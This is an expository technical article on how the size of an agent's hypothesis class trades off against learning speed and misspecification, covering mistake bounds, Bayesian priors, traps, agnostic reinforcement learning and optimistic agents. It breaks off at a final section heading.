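# How large an agent's hypothesis class should be: representing the environment against learning it

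## What a hypothesis class is and what its size costs

A hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world that a learning agent treats as possible before seeing any data. As observations come in, the agent discards or downgrades the descriptions that predict badly and relies on the rest. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of when such procedures succeed, usually take the class as given and prove limits on the agent's errors. Researchers in agent foundations, a smaller field that looks for exact definitions of rational agency, worry more about where the class comes from, especially when the world is bigger than the agent or contains other agents of the same kind.

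A large hypothesis class is more likely to contain a description of the environment that is true, or at least good enough to act on. But it generally comes with weaker limits on error, and it takes more computation to use.

### Environments, policies and priors

At each step, an agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things went. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the whole history and the agent's action. The rule can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, what happens at step 1,000 may depend on what the agent did at step 3.

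A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history. Its value in an environment is the expected sum of discounted future rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by gamma^k. The discount factor gamma is between 0 and 1, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − gamma), is roughly how many steps ahead matter. With gamma = 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead.

A hypothesis class here is a set of environments, and N is its size when it is finite. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a weight before any data is seen, with the weights summing to 1. After each observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

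A learning problem is realizable if the hypothesis class contains the true environment and, for a Bayesian agent, the prior gives that environment a weight above zero. Game theorists call this property a grain of truth, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded World-Models*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The class is misspecified if no hypothesis in it is the true environment.

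Prediction is the simplest special case. The agent watches a sequence of bits, its only action is to guess the next one, and the guess has no effect on the sequence. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of wrong guesses that holds whichever hypothesis in the class is true. Under misspecification, when no hypothesis in the class is true, the bound generally fails, and theorists use regret instead. Sharma and Murthy (2019), in *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class*, define regret as the learner's mistakes over T rounds minus the mistakes of the best hypothesis in the class over the same rounds.

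### Why the class has to leave something out

An agent predicting an infinite binary sequence can avoid the choice by admitting every sequence and favouring none, but then it never learns anything about the next bit. The prior that favours none is the one a fair coin generates. Under it, 0 and 1 are equally probable after any finite string of bits, so an agent that has seen a million zeros in a row still gives the next zero a probability of one half.

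Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, showed that the problem remains for cleverer predictors. He counts a predictor as successful on a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Any predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. If a predictor makes no mistake after bit n, then the first n bits and the predictor's rule determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of bits, so the predictor can succeed on only countably many sequences.

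A more lenient standard lets the predictor keep making mistakes forever, provided that their share of all guesses tends to zero. Each predictor then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but Belot proves that these sequences still form a meagre set, which is negligible in the topological sense. He also describes an "evil twin" for each predictor, which always guesses the opposite bit and succeeds only on sequences where the original fails.

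Any given predictor can still be improved. For every countable list of sequences, there is a new predictor that learns all of them and everything the old one learned. A predictor's range can therefore be extended indefinitely but never completed. A similar limit applies to priors. A prior can give positive weight to at most countably many hypotheses, because its weights must add up to 1. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, these positive weights cannot all be equal, because any fixed positive weight, added infinitely often, exceeds 1.

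Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. The best-known version concerns classification, where a learner sees some inputs with their labels, 0 or 1, and must label the rest. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized this version, which states that every learning algorithm fails on some distribution of examples. To see why, suppose there are 2m equally likely inputs and the learner has seen at most m of them. Exactly half of the labellings that agree with what it saw give any particular unseen input the label 1. Averaged over these labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, and so on at least a quarter of all inputs. On at least one labelling it must do at least as badly as this average, while another learner that assumed that labelling from the start would make no errors.

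Sterkenburg (2023) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that learning theory's guarantees still have value despite the no-free-lunch theorems, because the guarantees are relative to a class. A typical learning method takes data and a hypothesis class as inputs, and the theory guarantees that it does nearly as well as the best member of that class. The no-free-lunch theorems show that any fixed class fails to fit some situations. Sterkenburg accepts the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's complaint that the theory gives no guidance on which class to choose, but replies that inquiry never starts from nothing and that people can use the theory to proceed from beliefs they already hold. This is a reasonable defence of the guarantees, but it leaves the choice of class largely to judgement.

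### Approximation error and estimation error

A learner with a restricted class can go wrong in two ways. Its best hypothesis may still be wrong, and it may not have found its best hypothesis yet. For a learner that picks the hypothesis h′ from the class H, Sterkenburg writes the split as

error(h′) = min over h in H of error(h) + [error(h′) − min over h in H of error(h)]

where error(h) is the expected error rate of h on new cases. The first term is the approximation error. It depends on the class and the world, and no amount of data reduces it. The bracketed term is the estimation error, which shrinks with more data and tends to be larger for richer classes. Adding hypotheses can only lower the approximation error or leave it where it was, while it usually raises the estimation error.

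For example, let H_p be the class of all binary sequences in which each bit after the first p equals the bit p places earlier. The first p bits can be chosen freely and determine the rest, so H_p has 2^p members. Suppose the true sequence repeats the block 110100100010 forever. This block has 12 bits, five ones and seven zeros, and the sequence has no shorter period.

H_5 cannot represent the sequence, which repeats a block of length 12. Over 60 rounds, each of the five positions in a repeating 5-bit pattern lines up with each of the twelve positions in the block exactly once. The best member of H_5 is therefore the sequence of all zeros, which predicts the more common bit every time. It errs on 5 rounds in every 12 however long it runs, and all of this is approximation error. H_12 and H_60 both contain the true sequence (60 is a multiple of 12), so their approximation error is zero, and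 all that matters is how long the learner takes to find the right member.

### The halving algorithm

The most obvious way to search a class is to pick any hypothesis that agrees with the data so far and keep it until it fails. Sharma and Murthy call this algorithm Consistent. Each mistake eliminates at least one hypothesis, so if the class has N hypotheses and includes the true one, the algorithm makes at most N − 1 mistakes. It can reach that limit. For example, a class might contain 1,000 sequences of 0s, each with a single 1 in a different one of the first 1,000 places. If the true sequence has its 1 in the last of those places, a learner that always picks the sequence whose 1 comes next will be wrong 999 times.

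The halving algorithm, which Nick Littlestone used in the 1980s to prove mistake bounds, lets the hypotheses vote. At each round the learner

- collects all hypotheses that agree with every bit so far,
- guesses the bit that the majority of them predict (say 1, if there is a tie),
- sees the true bit and removes every hypothesis that predicted the other one.

Under realizability, this learner makes at most log2 N mistakes. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the surviving hypotheses are also wrong and the learner discards them, so at most N/2^M hypotheses survive after M mistakes. The learner never discards the true hypothesis, so at least one survives. Therefore 1 ≤ N/2^M, which means M ≤ log2 N.

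For H_p the bound is log2(2^p) = p. The learner therefore makes at most 12 mistakes on the example sequence with H_12, and at most 60 with H_60, which also contains the sequence. With the tie rule above, we can also count the actual mistakes. Until the learner has seen p bits, the remaining hypotheses split evenly on the next bit, so it guesses 1. With H_12 it makes seven mistakes, one on each zero in the first block, and none after that. With H_60 it guesses 1 through five copies of the block and makes 35 mistakes before it starts to predict correctly. With H_5 only one hypothesis is left after five rounds, and the sequence contradicts it by round 17 at the latest. The learner then has no hypothesis to vote with and no guarantee.

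No algorithm can guarantee fewer than p mistakes for H_p, because an adversary can answer each of the first p guesses with the opposite bit and then repeat those p bits, which produces a sequence in H_p. For some other classes, log2 N is too high. Halving makes at most one mistake on the 1,000 sequences with a single 1, although log2 1,000 is nearly 10. The exact measure is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every learner while keeping its answers consistent with some hypothesis in the class. Sharma and Murthy present the proof that no algorithm can beat this number and that a refinement of halving attains it. The Littlestone dimension never exceeds log2 N, so the size of a finite class gives a safe, though sometimes loose, upper bound.

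### What prior weights change

A plain majority vote counts all hypotheses equally, so it cannot handle an infinite class, but a weighted vote can. Each hypothesis votes with its prior weight, and the learner follows the side with more weight, then removes the hypotheses that were wrong. The total weight starts at 1 and falls by at least half with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is at most 1/2^M. It can never drop below w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, so w ≤ 1/2^M and the learner makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes. If N hypotheses have equal weights, w is 1/N and the bound is log2 N again.

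This allows one class to cover every period at once. Give the weight 1/(p(p+1)) to each period p = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ..., and they add up to exactly 1, because each equals 1/p − 1/(p+1). Within each period, share the weight equally among the 2^p sequences. The example sequence then has the weight

w = 1/(12 × 13) × 1/2^12

plus a negligible amount from its membership in H_24, H_36 and so on. The bound is 12 + log2 156, or about 19.3, and since mistakes come in whole numbers the learner makes at most 19. Not knowing the period has added seven to the 12 mistakes that H_12 allows. Anyone who had guarded against long periods by choosing H_60 would have had a guarantee of only 60, from a class that still leaves out most periods. On this particular sequence the weighted vote in fact errs seven times, exactly as often as halving with H_12.

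These weights lower the bound for short periods but raise it for long ones. A sequence whose shortest period is 60 has a bound of 71, compared with 60 under H_60. Any weights on infinitely many hypotheses must tend to zero, so log2(1/w) has no upper limit across the class. Although each periodic sequence has a finite bound, no single bound therefore holds for all of them.

A Bayesian agent that states probabilities rather than bare guesses satisfies a closely related bound. Its predictions come from the Bayesian mixture, the average of all hypotheses weighted by their prior probabilities. The usual score for such predictions is logarithmic loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what then happened, added up over all rounds. The mixture contains each hypothesis h with its weight w, so it gives any string of observations at least w times the probability that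 h gives it. Taking logarithms,

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + ln(1/w)

after any number of rounds. MIRI describes the weights as trust in a panel of experts: the agent moves trust towards any expert that predicts better than it does, and ends up copying that expert before it has lost more than this fixed amount.

In the periodic example, the true hypothesis predicts with certainty and has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most 12 ln 2 + ln 156, or about 13.4. If the agent guesses whichever bit it finds more probable, each wrong guess means that it gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2 to the total loss. The number of wrong guesses is therefore at most 13.4 divided by ln 2, or about 19.3, which agrees with the earlier bound.

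The logarithmic bound holds against every hypothesis in the class, including false ones, so it still holds when the class is misspecified. But it only compares the mixture with those hypotheses, so if they are all poor, as they are in H_5 here, the mixture may be poor too.

### Counting votes

Doubling the class size N adds only one mistake to the halving bound, although for agents whose actions affect what they observe, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N. A larger class also takes more computation. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024), which uses halving to label points in a network, notes that a straightforward implementation must list all surviving hypotheses in every round. Doubling the class then doubles the work. H_60 has about 1.15 × 10^18 members, so a machine that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 36 years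 to count the first vote.

The learner doesn't have to count votes this way if the class has a structure that allows a shortcut. In H_60 the votes tie for 60 rounds, and after that the single survivor repeats the first 60 bits, so the learner only needs to store those bits. The infinite class of all periods is nearly as easy. At round t, every period of t or more leaves the next bit free, so its votes cancel and the learner only needs to check the t − 1 shorter periods against the data. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) gives thresholds as an example of a structured class where halving can be efficient. A threshold is a rule that answers 0 below some cut-off and 1 from there on. The surviving cut-offs always form an unbroken stretch, so the learner only needs to remember its two ends. A class of unrelated hypotheses allows no such shortcut, and for AIXI, an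 idealized agent whose class holds all computable environments, no computer can do the exact calculation.

### Traps

In the prediction game, a wrong guess counts as one mistake, reveals the right answer and does no harm to later rounds. An agent that acts, however, may face a trap, which is an action whose bad consequences it can never undo. A class that contains traps may allow no guarantee at all, even if it is tiny and contains the true hypothesis.

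Suppose two environments, E and F, each offer two possible first actions, X and Y. In E, X leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and Y leads to a reward of 0 at every step forever. In F the two actions are swapped. Later actions have no effect. If the class contains only one of these environments, the best policy is obvious. If it contains both, no policy is good in each. With gamma = 0.99, the best possible value is 100. A policy that takes X with probability q has an expected value of 100q in E and 100(1 − q) in F, so it falls short by 50 or more in at least one of them. A more patient agent does no better, since with gamma = 0.999 the best value is 1,000 and the shortfall is at least 500.

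Here N is 2, so the halving bound is one mistake. The bound holds because after one step the agent knows which environment it is in, but by then it can't use that knowledge. If the agent could choose again at every step, with X or Y determining only that step's reward, it would lose at most one unit of reward with the same two hypotheses.

Prior weights also have a different effect when environments contain traps. A Bayesian agent that gives E a weight of 0.9 and F a weight of 0.1 will take X. If F is the true environment, the agent receives nothing from then on. With a weight of 0.1 on the truth in the prediction game, it would have made at most three mistakes. Theorists who want a guarantee for every environment in the class therefore usually restrict the class to environments where the agent can recover from any short run of errors. Alternatively, they can require only that the agent do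 as well as possible on average under its own prior, which in this example means trusting that the prior favours the right environment.

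## A small class in a world it cannot represent

An agent with a small hypothesis class learns quickly and needs little computation, but it may do badly in a world that its class leaves out. Sometimes it settles on a decent approximation. It can also get the worst possible result while following a policy that is nearly perfect for every environment in its class.

### Laplace's rule on growing runs

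Laplace's rule of succession predicts the flips of a coin of unknown bias. After n flips with h heads, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. A Bayesian agent makes this prediction if it assumes the flips are independent with a fixed probability of heads and starts with equal weight on every value of that probability. Its hypothesis class is infinite, but a single number describes each hypothesis and the agent only needs to store two counts.

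If the coin has a fixed bias, the prediction converges to it. If heads and tails alternate instead, no coin in the class matches the sequence, but the prediction still converges to 1/2, the long-run frequency of heads. The agent misses the pattern, but no coin in the class would forecast better in the long run.

Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. The first 31 flips include 21 heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails. The rule still favours heads for the first 11, and by the end of the run its probability of heads has fallen to 22/65, or about 1/3. The next run is 64 heads, and the prediction keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3 forever, with each swing taking twice as long as the one before. More data doesn't help, because the agent ends each run more certain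 than ever of a bias that the next run contradicts.

Always predicting that the last flip will repeat would be wrong only once per run. Laplace's rule can't learn to do this, because the flips are independent under all its hypotheses.

### A learner that passes inside its class and fails outside

An agent that acts can fail more completely. A bandit is an environment in which the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current action, as with a row of slot machines. Suppose the observation is always 0 or 1 and the agent has two actions, A and B. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives a reward of 0, whatever the observation. The agent knows this, so it should always take A.

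Consider a learner that starts with B and keeps taking B for as long as the observations read 010101... After the first deviation, it takes A forever. This is an absurd policy, yet it has low regret in every bandit. If B produces 0 and 1 with equal probability, the pattern survives k steps with probability 1/2^k, so the expected discounted loss is

1 + gamma/2 + (gamma/2)^2 + ... = 1/(1 − gamma/2)

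The best policy has a value of 1/(1 − gamma). The learner's expected regret, as a share of that value, is (1 − gamma)/(1 − gamma/2), or about 0.02 when gamma is 0.99. In the worst bandit for this learner, B produces 0 nearly three times in four, but this only raises the share to about 0.021. The share tends to zero in every bandit as gamma approaches 1, which is the usual definition of learning a class.

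In a world where the observations alternate, the learner takes B at every step. With gamma = 0.99, it earns 0 out of a possible 100.

Enlarging the class to contain every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other rules out the trick for 010101..., but not for every sequence. A two-state environment produces 010101..., so a learner for the larger class has to do well there. The trick still works with the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (a number that no square above 1 divides, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 or 10) and a 0 everywhere else. This sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, so if the agent always takes B, each finite-state environment eventually departs from it with probability 1. A learner can therefore take B while the observations follow the square-free pattern, switch to a sound algorithm after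 the first deviation, and still have regret that tends to zero in each environment in the class.

Any class that leaves out some sequences has this weakness. It matters because the square-free sequence follows a rule that takes one line to state, and a real environment might well follow a rule like that. If the missing sequences were all random strings, the weakness would hardly matter, because the world would almost never produce the particular string that triggers the failure.

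### What Bayes-optimality rescues

One could fairly object that nobody would build such a learner. A natural way to exclude it is to require Bayes-optimality, meaning that the agent follows the policy with the highest average value under its prior. This is sometimes enough. Suppose the class contains only oblivious environments, in which the agent's actions do not affect its observations, and at least one hypothesis with positive weight gives every finite sequence some probability, as a fair coin does. A Bayes-optimal agent then never takes a dominated action, one that gives less reward than some alternative whatever the observation. If its policy took B after some history, switching to A would raise the reward for that step and leave all later observations unchanged, so the policy could not have been optimal. The agent therefore takes A from the start in the alternating world, even if its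 class contains nothing that alternates.

The argument fails once the class includes environments where actions affect later observations, because B might then be worth its cost. Suppose that an observation of 0 now pays 10 more than an observation of 1, and that the observations spell out in Morse code, "Take B until step 1,000, and a long string of zeros will follow." The world is oblivious, and the message is false. But if the agent's prior contains few other explanations for such messages, the agent will believe this one. When the zeros fail to arrive, the observations spell out a new message saying that the zeros will come after step 10,000, and so on.

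Suppose obeying at step t reduces reward by 1 immediately and has a one-half probability of adding 10 at step 10t. Obeying looks worthwhile as long as 5 × gamma^(9t) is greater than 1, which is true until t reaches about 0.18/(1 − gamma). An agent with an effective horizon of 10,000 steps would obey for about 1,800 of them. None of its hypotheses needs to contain a trap, since each promised effect ends. The example depends on a strange prior, but it shows that Bayes-optimality alone gives no general protection when the true environment is outside the class. Infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions (credal sets), are one proposed remedy.

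### Guarantees that survive misspecification

Some guarantees hold even if the class does not contain the truth. For example, a Bayesian mixture's logarithmic loss is at most ln(1/w) above that of any hypothesis with prior weight w.

Laplace's rule spreads its prior over a continuum, so no single coin has positive weight, but a similar bound applies. Let C be the number of sequences of n flips with exactly h heads. The rule gives each one probability 1/((n + 1) × C). Any fixed coin gives these C sequences equal probabilities, which sum to at most 1, so each is at most 1/C. The rule's loss therefore exceeds that of the best coin by at most ln(n + 1).

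After 63 flips of the growing runs, the rule has a loss of 42.0. The best coin, which lands heads one time in three, has a loss of 40.1. The difference of 1.9 is within the guaranteed limit of ln 64, about 4.2. But a predictor that gave a 90% probability to a repeat of the last flip would have had a loss of only 18.2. The guarantee holds but is of little use, because even the best coin predicts badly.

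A bound on total loss also leaves most of the agent's other conclusions unprotected. MIRI lists several things that can go wrong without realizability:

- the posterior can oscillate forever,
- the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated,
- its estimates of averages and other statistics may be arbitrarily bad,
- so may its estimates of hidden variables,
- and it may fail to identify what causes what.

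The growing runs show the first two problems. The posterior oscillates between biases of 2/3 and 1/3, and the predictions are miscalibrated. From flip 86 to flip 170, the rule always gives heads a probability above one half, averaging about 59%, but only 42 of these 85 flips are heads.

An algorithm called exponential weighting guarantees a limit on how much the learner's expected loss can exceed that of the best of N predictors. The guarantee holds for mistakes or any other loss between 0 and 1 per round. Each predictor starts with a weight of 1. In every round the learner picks a predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its guess. The learner then multiplies each predictor's weight by exp(−η × loss), where loss is that predictor's loss in the round and η is a small positive number that controls how fast the learner reacts.

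To get the regret bound, compare two limits on W, the total weight after T rounds. Let L be the learner's expected total loss and L_h the total loss of some predictor h. W is at least the weight of h alone, which is exp(−η L_h). For the upper limit, note that each round multiplies the total weight by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that this factor is at most exp(−η × average loss + η²/8), and the average loss is just the learner's expected loss in that round. Since the total weight starts at N,

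exp(−η L_h) ≤ W ≤ N × exp(−η L + η² T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L_h ≤ (ln N)/η + η T/8

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and the bound becomes √((T ln N)/2). With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 predictors, it is about 186, or fewer than two extra mistakes per 100 rounds. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, as long as it can't see the learner's random pick in advance. If one of the 1,000 predictors were perfect, the halving algorithm would make at most 9 mistakes, however many rounds were played. Without such a predictor, the bound grows with the square root of T, but as a share of all rounds it still shrinks toward zero.

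### When actions change what happens later

This kind of regret compares the learner's score with the score each predictor would have received on the same outcomes. If the learner's actions affect later outcomes, the comparison can be badly misleading, because a different policy would have led to different outcomes.

Suppose an agent and a partner repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. The partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 4 once and then 1 per round, or 10,003 over 10,000 rounds. Cooperating would have earned less in every round against the moves its partner actually made, so the agent has no regret relative to constant cooperation. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, its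 partner would have too, and the agent would have earned 30,000.

A more meaningful comparison is with what each policy would earn if the agent followed it. This is harder to estimate, because the agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, and a trap may prevent it from trying a second policy. Theorists often simplify the problem by dividing experience into episodes of H steps and returning the agent to the start after each, which removes permanent traps.

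Agnostic reinforcement learning uses this set-up. The learner receives a class of policies and must find one whose value is within epsilon of the best in the class, without assuming anything about the environment beyond a few basic conditions. One condition is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from a known negative result. With S states, A actions and N policies, some policy classes require a number of episodes proportional to

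min(A^H, N, S × A)/epsilon²

In classification, a learner can find a nearly best rule among N candidates with a number of examples proportional to (ln N)/epsilon², and ln N is about 14 when N is a million. With a million policies, two actions, episodes of 20 steps and a very large number of states, the minimum in the formula is a million, so the learner may do little better than to try each policy in turn. Every classification example tests all the rules, whereas an episode directly tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. If the agent acts at random, its 20 choices agree with a given policy about once in a million episodes.

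Some large classes are much easier to learn than this. Jia and colleagues give the example of policies that take action 1 in one particular state and action 0 in every other. The class may contain any number of such policies, but each takes action 1 at most once per episode, so a number of episodes polynomial in H is enough. They generalize the idea with a measure called spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in a class can reach at a single step of a single deterministic environment. If the learner has a simulator that it can restart from any state it has visited, low spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning. Without a simulator, it is not sufficient. Jia and colleagues construct a class with low spanning capacity that still takes more than polynomially many episodes to learn, and give an algorithm that succeeds under a further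 condition on the class.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on the same problem, gives a reason to work with policies rather than environments. The learner can replace each environment in a class with the best policy for it, and the new class is no larger than the old one. If the old class is realizable, meaning that it contains the true environment, the new one contains an optimal policy. The new class can also contain an optimal policy when the old one isn't realizable, because a good policy can be simple even where an accurate description of the environment is not. It is also often impractical to check whether a class of environments is realizable.

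### Slightly wrong features

Even when a class contains a nearly true hypothesis, learning a good policy can take far too many episodes to be practical. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They studied agents that describe each state and action with d numbers, called features, and estimate future reward as a weighted sum of them. Suppose each episode lasts H steps and has a total reward of at most 1, and that for every policy some weighted sum is accurate to within an error of order √(H/d). In the worst case, the agent still needs a number of episodes exponential in H to find a good policy. This is true even if the environment is deterministic and the agent already knows where every action leads, so that only the rewards are unknown.

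A tree of left and right choices 20 levels deep, with a reward at just one of its 2^20 ends, shows how this can happen. An agent with no further information has to try about half a million ends on average before it finds the reward. A space with a few thousand dimensions has room for over a million nearly perpendicular directions, so each state can have its own direction as its features. A weighted sum of these features, with the weights pointing along the rewarded end's direction, is large at that end and close to zero everywhere else. The features therefore fit the rewards with a small error, but they barely help the agent find the right end, because an equally good weighted sum exists for every end where the reward could be.

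Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy had shown earlier that polynomially many episodes are enough in deterministic environments if the features are exactly right. Two replies followed in 2019, one by Van Roy and Shi Dong and the other by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári. Du and colleagues report that both extended the negative result to bandits and proved matching positive results, which show that its dependence on the error and on d is tight. Features with small errors can therefore still be useful, but the tolerable error shrinks as d grows. Adding features may reduce the error, but it also makes the agent more sensitive to the error that remains.

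### Worlds bigger than the agent

In the cases so far, the designer could in principle have chosen a better class. Some researchers argue that agents in realistic settings will always have a class that is too small. Khurram Javed presented this "big world hypothesis" in a talk for the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023* and published it with Richard Sutton in 2024. The hypothesis is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Javed concluded that algorithms that need little computation and learn continually are a promising approach.

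*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in such a world, the environment seems to the agent to change constantly. The growing runs, for example, follow one unchanging rule, but an agent that only considers coins sees a coin whose bias keeps switching. This agent would do better to forget all but the last three flips. If it applied Laplace's rule to those alone, it would guess wrong only twice at the start of each long run, rather than for a third of the run. Its hypotheses would still be false, but it would track the world instead of trying to converge on a final answer.

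Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the agent's problem as choosing which information to take in, keep and discard. They argue that existing test environments capture this poorly, partly because the changes in them are artificial. Researchers can instead limit the agent's memory or computation. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to build in, and may reduce what an agent gains from a larger capacity. They treat the agent as a computation that occupies a finite part of an unbounded environment, so the environment is always larger than the agent. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours and that can simulate any computer.

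Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for these agents, "interactivity", which is roughly how complex an agent's future behaviour is while remaining predictable from its past. They show that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, standard deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. These results support continual learning for this goal, but an agent with an ordinary reward may still face a task where a fixed policy is good enough.

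### What broad competence requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent cannot be competent at a wide enough range of goals by learning only which actions work, without a model of its world. The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic and that, for every goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − delta) times the best possible.

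Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − delta)))

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. If its first action is A, it succeeds when at most k out of m later attempts at the transition work. If its first action is B, it succeeds when more than k of them work. A competent agent takes B for small k and A for large k. It switches near k = mP, so the value of k/m at the switch approximates P. If P is 0.3 and delta is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001.

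Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

If both the theorem's conclusion and the big world hypothesis hold for an environment, no agent there can be competent at every long goal, though an agent can still be competent at some of them. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal for all goals concerning only the next step need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. Even a broadly competent agent can leave out very rare transitions, because the theorem limits the absolute error, and a probability of 0.001 may be smaller than that limit. The theorem shows that the agent's policy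 contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that delta is below one half. He points out that the extension depends on how the goals are stated. In his proof they refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The proof also has no penalty for taking a long time, so wandering at random is an optimal way to reach a state. He warns that the result might be false with such a penalty. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, it would have nothing to learn about the hidden states.

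## A finite list of arbitrary environments

Most of the failures in the previous section arose because the class left out the true environment. Suppose an agent has a list of N environments and knows that one of them is true. The environments can be anything. The next observation may depend on the whole history, and evidence about one environment need not bear on any other. Realizability holds by assumption, and the remaining problem is how long the agent acts badly before it has learned enough. In the worst case this time grows in proportion to N, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most log2 N mistakes when it only has to predict.

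### The optimistic agent

The simplest case is a list of deterministic environments, in which the history and the action fix the next observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − gamma). Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, proposed an agent that always acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data still allow. The agent

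- works out the best policy for each environment on the list, and its value from the current history onwards,
- picks the environment where this value is highest and follows its best policy,
- removes every environment that predicted a different observation or reward from the one it just received,
- picks again once it has removed the environment it was following.

This agent can act optimally on a false hypothesis. It follows an environment whose optimal value is the highest among those not yet ruled out, and the true environment is never ruled out. If the data never contradict the environment it follows, the agent receives exactly the rewards that environment predicts. No policy could then do better in the true environment, however wrong the hypothesis is about actions the agent never takes.

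A Bayesian agent has no such guarantee, even with two hypotheses. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with six squares in a row. The agent starts on the first square, where the reward is 0 per step. The reward is −1 on the next four squares, and on the last it is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. With gamma = 0.9, walking to the last square and staying there has a discounted return of 3.1 if the reward there is +1. If it is −1, going there and back has a return of −6.1. A Bayesian agent sets out only if it gives the +1 environment a probability above about 66%. Otherwise it stays on the first square forever, and its probabilities never change because it sees nothing new. Staying is optimal under its prior, but if the last square does give +1, the agent's return is 3.1 below the optimum at every step.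 The optimistic agent walks to the last square to find out, which lowers its return by at most 6.1, and only once.

### Proof of the error bound

Call a step bad if the agent's policy from that step onwards is worth more than epsilon less than the best policy from the same step onwards. Sunehag and Hutter proved that the optimistic agent has at most

(N − 1) × ln(1/(epsilon(1 − gamma)))/(1 − gamma)

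bad steps. (Their 2012 paper has N in place of N − 1.)

The proof first shows that the agent's choice remains the most favourable one until the data contradict it. Suppose the agent starts to follow environment A, and some steps later another remaining environment B has a higher best value than A. Since neither has left the list, both predicted the same rewards until then. The agent could have planned from the start to take the same actions up to this point and then switch to B's best policy. That plan would have been worth more in B than A's best policy in A, so the agent would have picked B instead of A.

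Now let L be the number of steps after which the remaining rewards can add at most epsilon to the value. Rewards from L steps ahead onwards are worth at most gamma^L/(1 − gamma), which equals epsilon when

L = ln(1/(epsilon(1 − gamma)))/ln(1/gamma)

If the data from the next L steps do not contradict A, the agent receives the rewards that A predicts for those steps. Its value is then at least A's best value minus epsilon, and A's best value is at least the best value in the true environment, so the current step is not bad. Bad steps can therefore occur only within the L steps before the data contradict the environment the agent is following. Each contradiction removes at least one environment and never the true one, so there are at most N − 1 contradictions and at most (N − 1) × L bad steps. Since ln(1/gamma) is at least 1 − gamma, the bound follows.

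With N = 1,000, gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible value, L is about 44 and the bound is about 46,000 steps. Reducing epsilon to 0.01 raises the bound only to about 69,000. The formula gives infinity at epsilon = 0, but Sunehag and Hutter prove separately that the agent's policy is exactly optimal from some step on. In both cases, the last bad steps can come arbitrarily late, because a false environment might match the true one for a million steps before the data contradict it.

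### Why acting costs N

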